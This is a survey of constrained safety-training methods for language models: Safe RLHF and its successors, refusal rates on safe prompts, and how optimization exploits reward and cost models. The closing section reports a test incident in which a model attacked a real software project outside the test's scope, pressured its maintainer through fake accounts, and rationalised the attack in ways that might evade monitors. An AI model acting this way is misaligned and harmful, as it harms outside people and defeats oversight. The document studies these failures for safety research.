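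They also tested for excessive caution with XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

| Training method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs won by a harmful answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
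| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs in which a harmful answer won had little effect, so the swaps matter. SafeDPO was the safest method but refused almost four times as many safe prompts as Safe RLHF. This fits its design, which bans harmful answers and leaves no allowance for borderline ones. SafeDPO has no threshold that a developer could raise to accept a few more harmful answers in exchange for fewer refusals.

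Five annotators also rated two answers from each model to 100 questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 0.932 and 0.497. The starting model scored only 0.43 for safety but 0.868 for helpfulness. By this measure, safety training made the model much less helpful, whereas the 2023 raters had found large gains in helpfulness. Kim and colleagues' automatic evaluations also disagree with the new ratings, which they attribute to different criteria for helpfulness. On dangerous requests, safety training lowers helpfulness scores a lot if only answering the question counts as helpful, but only a little if a polite refusal counts too.

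### Primal-dual DPO

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, kept the limit and the multiplier but trained two models instead of three:

1. Train a language model π_r with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons.
2. For the current λ, train a second model π on the harmlessness comparisons.
3. Estimate the second model's average cost and adjust λ.
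4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 works because the ideal model for r − λc differs from the ideal model for r only through the cost. Apart from a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt, the cost of an answer is:

c(y) = (β / λ) × log(π_r(y) / π(y))

An answer's cost determines how much less likely the second model should be to give it than the helpful-only model. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, if one answer's cost is 0.1 higher than another's, the second model has to lower its probability relative to the other answer's by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Training fits these implied costs to the annotators' comparisons.

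In step 3 of the theoretical version, people judge many times whether each sampled answer is safe. If 27% of the replies are "unsafe", the logistic formula gives a cost of log(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1. Du and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the violation of the limit can come arbitrarily close to zero, given enough rounds, enough human replies and comparisons that cover the relevant answers. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds.

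The experiments used two simpler versions because collecting human replies during training is expensive. One fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and so had no adaptive limit. The other started from the model with λ = 2 and adjusted λ using the Beaver cost model, which took less than an hour.

Both versions did better than all the other methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Beaver-v3 still did better on the Safe RLHF test prompts, but training it takes much more memory. The fixed-λ version fits on one 96 GB processor, while Safe RLHF's developers used eight with 80 GB each. SafeDPO did worse in these tests, but Du and colleagues left out the extra fine-tuning that its developers perform first.

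The threshold proved hard to interpret. Raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 increased the model's average cost from −2.5 to 5.6, as measured by another version of the Beaver cost model. Raising it by only 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, increased the average helpfulness score from −10.0 to −4.3. Setting the acceptable cost directly is much less useful when the cost has no natural unit and another cost model measures it on a different scale.

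### Getting the final model to converge

A guarantee for a model drawn at random from the training rounds is inconvenient because developers normally deploy the last model. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (February 2026), Li, Ju and Shroff aimed to make the last model converge.

They illustrate the difficulty with a simple game. One player chooses x to make x × y large, and the other chooses y to make it small. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take small steps in their preferred directions, they circle the solution and slowly move away from it. With a step size of 0.1, they are about 64% farther away after 100 steps, though their average position can still approach the solution. A policy and its multiplier can circle in the same way.

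Their remedy is to predict where the other side is heading. In each round, the method makes provisional updates to the policy and the multiplier, then uses those predictions to make the real updates. The version for language models predicts only for the multiplier, replacing the current violation with:

2 × current violation − previous violation

If the cost exceeded the limit by 3 last time and by 2 now, the update uses 1, because the violation is already shrinking. The update accounts for how fast the violation is changing, as the PID method for robots does.

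Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting with exact calculations, the distance from the latest policy and multiplier to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a region around the optimum, whose size depends on the approximation errors. The optimum is defined using the learned cost, so convergence does not correct a faulty cost model.

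The researchers tested the method on the earlier two-action problem, with a KL penalty added. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while the new method settled on the right policy. They then trained Alpaca-7B with the Beaver reward and cost models. The new method ended within the safety limit and scored better than ordinary updates on both reward and safety.

They deliberately made this test difficult for the ordinary method. The language model's learning rate was about five times as high as in the 2023 experiments, and the multiplier's step size was 12 to 50 times as high. The results show that the new method tolerates aggressive settings, but not that Safe RLHF fails to settle with its original settings.

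### Applying the constraint during generation

All these methods change the language model's weights, so a developer who wants a different limit may have to train again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the weights unchanged and applies the constraint when the model writes an answer. LARA still needs a reward model and a cost model.

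For any λ, the ideal constrained model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

π₀(y|x) × exp((r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y)) / β)

The only unknown is λ, so training the model reduces to finding one number. LARA samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts, scores them and reweights them with this formula. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which the average cost equals the limit.

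Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give two answers, one with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other with a reward of 1 and no cost. The limit on expected cost is 0.3, and β is 1. With λ = 0, the first answer gets a probability of 73%, so the expected cost is 0.73, which is over the limit. The probability falls to 50% at λ = 1 and 27% at λ = 2. The search ends at λ ≈ 1.85, where the probability is 30% and the expected cost equals the limit.

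When a user sends a prompt, the model writes N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. This only approximates the formula, because the system always takes the top-scoring answer instead of drawing one at random. Chittepu and colleagues also applied the score to methods that guide the choice of each token, but λ is only a heuristic in those methods.

On Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but made the answers less helpful. The pattern was the same on Qwen-2.5-3B. For Llama, choosing among whole answers with the calibrated λ gave more helpful answers than SafeDPO and about equally harmless ones, as scored by the Beaver models. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the word-by-word methods gave less helpful answers than the starting model.

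Applying a new limit with LARA takes little compute, but each reply requires writing and scoring N answers. LARA also leaves the model itself unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the selection step gets its original behavior. If users ask riskier questions than the calibration prompts, the chosen λ may be too small.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, and its ratings differed little between the values of λ. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, which suggests that it largely rated overall quality. Du and colleagues, like SafeDPO's developers, suspected that GPT-4 gives safer answers higher marks for helpfulness. This weakens the 2023 comparison with fixed weights, which relied on GPT-4 to judge the two qualities separately.

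### How implicit the requirements are

In Safe RLHF, the language model is not given the annotators' instructions, so it has to learn what is harmful from their judgments. The annotators, however, had a largely explicit safety requirement. They had a list of 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations, animal abuse and controversial political topics, and could label an answer harmless only if it posed no risk in any of them. One guide explained the categories with examples, and another explained how to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because annotators had found the two hard to distinguish.

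Dai and colleagues also screened their annotators, keeping the 70 of about 200 candidates who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. They then accepted a batch of labels only if at least 90% of a sample agreed with their own judgment. This screening made the data more consistent but removed much of the variation in what people find harmful, so the cost model largely learned the researchers' reading of a written policy.

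Part of the safety requirement was still unwritten. No guide can state exactly when a joke becomes hate speech or which of two bad answers is worse, and the annotators' 66.5% agreement suggests that the instructions left room for both judgment and error. People could also apply the categories, unlike a list of forbidden words, to unforeseen situations such as the request for a racist Python program.

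The cost model may miss harms outside the 14 categories. For example, an answer that encourages a lonely user to rely on the chatbot instead of friends does not clearly belong to any category. An annotator who follows the guide may therefore label it harmless, and the cost model will learn to treat it as harmless. The figure of 2.45% harmful answers would not reveal this problem, because it came from the same annotators.

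Safe RLHF therefore shows that a model can learn a policy that people can apply but cannot write as a formula. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn requirements nobody has written down. To test that, researchers could show answers to people who have not seen the guide and ask them to mark anything they object to and explain why. If the cost model also gave high costs to answers that people objected to for reasons outside the 14 categories, it would have learned more than the written policy.

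### Use by leading developers

Dai and colleagues say that, unlike their method, training Meta's Llama 2 required setting the weights between rewards and costs by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* similarly says that RLHF generally uses one reward model for both helpfulness and safety, or combines two reward models with a heuristic.

Safe RLHF and the successors described above are not examples of a leading developer using constrained training for a released model in 2025 or 2026. Their experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Safe RLHF also handled only single replies, and Dai and colleagues left longer conversations for future work. An agent that works for hours could do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, so its cost model would have to score the whole sequence.

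## Whether learned constraints hold under optimization

Ray and colleagues conjectured that agents would meet safety requirements more robustly if training treated costs separately from rewards. Training tests any learned constraint, because the agent keeps searching for ways to earn more reward within the cost limit. An agent can stay within that limit and still violate the safety requirement if the cost model misjudges the behavior the agent settles on, if the limit holds only on average, or if the agent acts differently outside training.

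### How optimization finds a cost model's errors

The effect is best known from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label answers, then trained other reward models on those labels. When they trained a language model against one of these learned reward models, its gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, while its score from the learned model kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more data reduce it, but these aren't always feasible.

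An answer's learned score is its true quality plus an error, so choosing high-scoring answers also favors answers whose quality the score overestimates. Suppose quality and error are independent, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that will be quality. Quality still improves in this simple case, but it can fall if training leads to kinds of answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its errors may be much larger than the differences in quality.

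A limit on cost removes some of this pressure, because an agent already within the limit gains nothing from lowering its estimated cost further. But it still gains from more reward, and harmful behavior often earns more. Suppose a language model can give 1,000 different answers to a dangerous request, 900 of them harmful with a reward of 3 and 100 harmless with a reward of 1. If the cost model rejects 98% of the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones, 118 answers remain, 18 of them harmful. Choosing among these at random would produce a harmful answer about 15% of the time, while choosing the one with the highest reward would always produce a harmful answer.

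Safe RLHF limits the average estimated cost, which brings back some of the pressure to lower the estimates. With a limit of 0, one answer with an estimated cost of −20 offsets four with an estimated cost of 5. The agent therefore benefits from finding answers whose cost the model greatly underestimates.

An agent could exploit even a cost model that reproduced every label correctly. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people intend. For example, labelers may choose answers that only appear to match their intent. An agent trained against an accurate model of those labels would learn to exploit the labelers' mistakes.

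### Constraints against overoptimization

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the line matched the wording of a person's reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used constraints to raise each score only as far as it remained a good guide to quality. They judged the results by averaging several other measures of the text's quality and variety, without collecting human ratings.

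Training the model on either score alone made the evaluation result rise and then fall. The turning point is called the proxy point. Because the two scores are correlated, the best combination of scores differed from the two separate proxy points. This combination was estimated from ten training runs and used to set the thresholds.

The version that did best by the end of training kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while holding both scores at their thresholds. Its multipliers could become negative, so training lowered a score that rose above its threshold. A version that only required the scores to reach the thresholds did nearly as well. A third version maximized the scores with a cap on each, but it trained less stably and had worse results.

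The two better versions also scored higher than ordinary RLHF with fixed weights, even though the researchers had used ten runs to tune those weights. When they trained three times as long, the constrained model's performance held up better than the fixed-weight model's. This is some of the most direct evidence for the robustness conjecture, since it compares constraints with fixed weights as optimization continues.

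However, the benefit depended on good thresholds. Raising them by 10% pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, and lowering them by 10% made performance level off too early. To find good thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues needed the evaluation measure that the scores were supposed to stand in for. Their version that adjusts the thresholds during a single run still needs that measure. When a requirement is implicit, the true measure is people's judgment, so developers would have to keep asking people during training. The researchers suggest pausing training occasionally to do this.

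Neither of their scores came from preference comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single reward model based on a language model. It located the proxy point several times and used the most conservative value, giving up some possible improvement to lower the risk of overshooting.

A developer could apply the same idea to a cost model by setting a minimum cost, such as −5, and raising any lower cost to that minimum. The agent would then gain nothing from answers with implausibly low costs. But this would not help with harmful answers that the cost model mistakes for ordinary harmless ones.

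### Checking cost models against people

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model often reacted to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock. The cost model classified the reply as unsafe, although it said that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait.

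They attribute part of the problem to training with comparisons. Ten answers to one prompt give 45 pairs to compare but only 10 safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless answer that ranks below even safer ones may then get a positive cost, as if it were harmful. A model that relies on keywords can also miss harmful answers that avoid those words, and an agent could learn to write such answers.

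Researchers replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, then trained a language model against the classifier. Human experts checked the answers that this model and Safe RLHF's model gave to 1,000 prompts.

| Source of the answers | Answers the new classifier passed | Unsafe answers among them, according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's model | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
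| Model trained against the new classifier | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The second model had fewer unsafe answers than the first among those that passed the classifier. Exploiting the classifier would be expected to increase that number, so this is mild evidence against heavy exploitation. However, the two models differed in other ways, and the check covered only the finished models, not what would happen with further training. The classifier also still missed 56 unsafe answers, so reducing the learned cost further would not necessarily have removed them.

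### When the average hides rare harms

Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a cost of 50 and the other 99% have a cost of −1. The average is 0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.49, so the model meets a limit of 0 on average cost. If it answers a million prompts a day, 10,000 of its answers will be extremely harmful. Lowering the limit to −0.9 would reduce this to about 2,000, but any limit above −1 would still allow some.

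Several successors to Safe RLHF offer stronger guarantees. Some give more certainty that average predicted harm stays within the limit, some constrain more than the average, and others change how training enforces the limit.

### A high-confidence limit

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addresses the risk that a model meets the limit only by luck on the prompts that developers happened to use. It works in three steps:

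1. Set some prompts aside for a final test.
2. Train the model on the others with a stricter constraint, which adds a safety margin to the average cost. The margin grows with the spread of the costs.
3. Have the trained model answer the test prompts, and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

The bound in step 3 is:

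upper bound = average cost + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the confidence level. For 90% confidence, t is about 1.3.

In the example above, a test with 100 answers, one of which has a cost of 50, gives an upper bound of 0.17, so the model fails. With 400 answers, four of which have a cost of 50, the bound is −0.16 and the model passes. More data make it easier to release a model that gives an extremely harmful answer once in every 100 replies, because the guarantee covers only the average cost.

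The proof assumes that the average of the test costs follows a bell curve. This approximation is good in large samples but can fail in small ones when harms are rare. If the rare answers had a cost of 150 instead of 50, the true average would be 0.51, which is over the limit. But 100 test answers would include none of the rare ones 37% of the time, and the model would then pass, even though the intended error rate is 10%. With 1,000 test answers, the chance of missing them all is below 0.01%.

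The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Suppose a model's average cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and 8 on disguised requests for harmful information. The overall average is −1 if 10% of prompts are disguised requests, and 1 if 30% are. The paper introducing the method acknowledges that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection and leaves this problem to future work.

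In 30 trials with a small language model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well that test rejects unsafe models. In one trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

HC-RLHF has a more basic problem with what its limit means. It trains its cost model only on comparisons, which don't set a zero point, and leaves out the terms that Safe RLHF adds to set one. Its safety test can therefore be statistically sound even though nothing ties a cost of 0 to what people consider acceptable.

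### A limit on the whole distribution

RAD, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares all the trained model's costs with those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. One can picture the comparison by ranking each model's answers from lowest to highest cost and matching answers of equal rank. The constraint requires a minimum total improvement, κ:

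the average over all ranks of max(0, reference cost − new cost) ≥ κ

Both costs come from the same cost model, so adding a constant to every cost changes nothing. This avoids HC-RLHF's problem with the zero point.

But the formula counts only improvements. Suppose 99% of the reference model's answers have a cost of 10 and 1% have a cost of 20. After training, 99% have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50. The improvement is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, which satisfies the constraint if κ is 10, the value used in the experiments. The worst 1% of answers have become much more harmful, but the formula counts that change as zero.

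Developers can give more weight to the worst answers. In the example, if all the weight were on the worst 1%, the improvement would be zero and the model would fail. The theory guarantees a reduction of κ in the chosen measure of risk only if no rank with any weight gets worse. If some do, the guaranteed reduction shrinks by their weighted average increase in cost. According to Chittepu and colleagues, such increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

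They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several weightings. One that considered only the highest-cost answers produced 97% safe answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but the answers were less helpful. They measured safety with the same cost model they had used for training.

An independent check gave a less clear result. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini rated that version's answers better than Safe RLHF's 29% of the time, worse 25% of the time, and tied the rest of the time. The largest margin for any weighting was 30% to 21%. Putting more weight on the worst answers may therefore help with unfamiliar prompts, but less than the cost model's scores might suggest.

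### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a large fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit:

maximize J(π) − λ × max(0, C(π) − d)

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10 and λ is 100. Breaking the limit can raise the average reward by at most 10, so a violation of more than 0.1 would cost more than it could gain. The best policy's average cost can therefore exceed the limit by at most 0.1. (If rewards can be as low as −10, the possible gain is 20 and the bound is 0.2.)

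This guarantee applies to a policy that solves the problem exactly, and training a neural network may not produce one. The researchers also chose a moderate λ by experiment instead of calculating it from the largest possible reward. They state that the method enforces safety on average, not for each answer.

The classifier's costs range from 0 to 1, so an extremely safe answer can't offset many harmful ones. If the classifier is accurate and confident, the average cost is roughly the share of harmful answers. A limit of 0.05 would then allow about 5% of answers to be harmful, no matter how severe the harm is.

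In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the model trained this way gave the less harmful answer 677 times and Safe RLHF's model 455 times, with 40 ties. The new model was trained with a fixed penalty and Safe RLHF's with an adaptive multiplier, which had beaten every fixed weight in the 2023 comparison. Unlike those fixed weights, the new penalty switches off below the limit. The researchers also replaced the cost model, so the result does not show which change helped.

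HC-RLHF, RAD and Certifiable Safe RLHF all give guarantees about the learned cost. If the cost model gives an unsafe answer a low score, that answer counts as safe in a proof that the policy meets the limit. The 56 unsafe answers that passed the new classifier would count as safe no matter how strict the confidence level or how large the penalty.

### The gap between judging and acting

A model can also recognize that an action is harmful and still take it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned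 actions in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally limit cyberattacks.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. They added details to the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, when they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the test, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue instead of asking, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

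Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this. They also did not compare models trained with and without a limit on a learned cost. The incident is therefore evidence of a gap between a model's judgments and its actions, but it does not test constrained training.

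Safe RLHF's cost model scores single replies, so a low average cost on those replies is weak evidence of how the trained language model would behave during hours of work with software tools. In ordinary Lagrangian training, the Lagrange multiplier stops adjusting to violations when training ends, so it can't correct for them later.

Developers could keep using a cost model to check an agent's actions after training, but the agent's reasoning might mislead the cost model. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on weak grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues report that similar reasoning in an earlier incident would probably have kept one of Anthropic's monitors from flagging the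 behavior.

In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drop reflected safer behavior.
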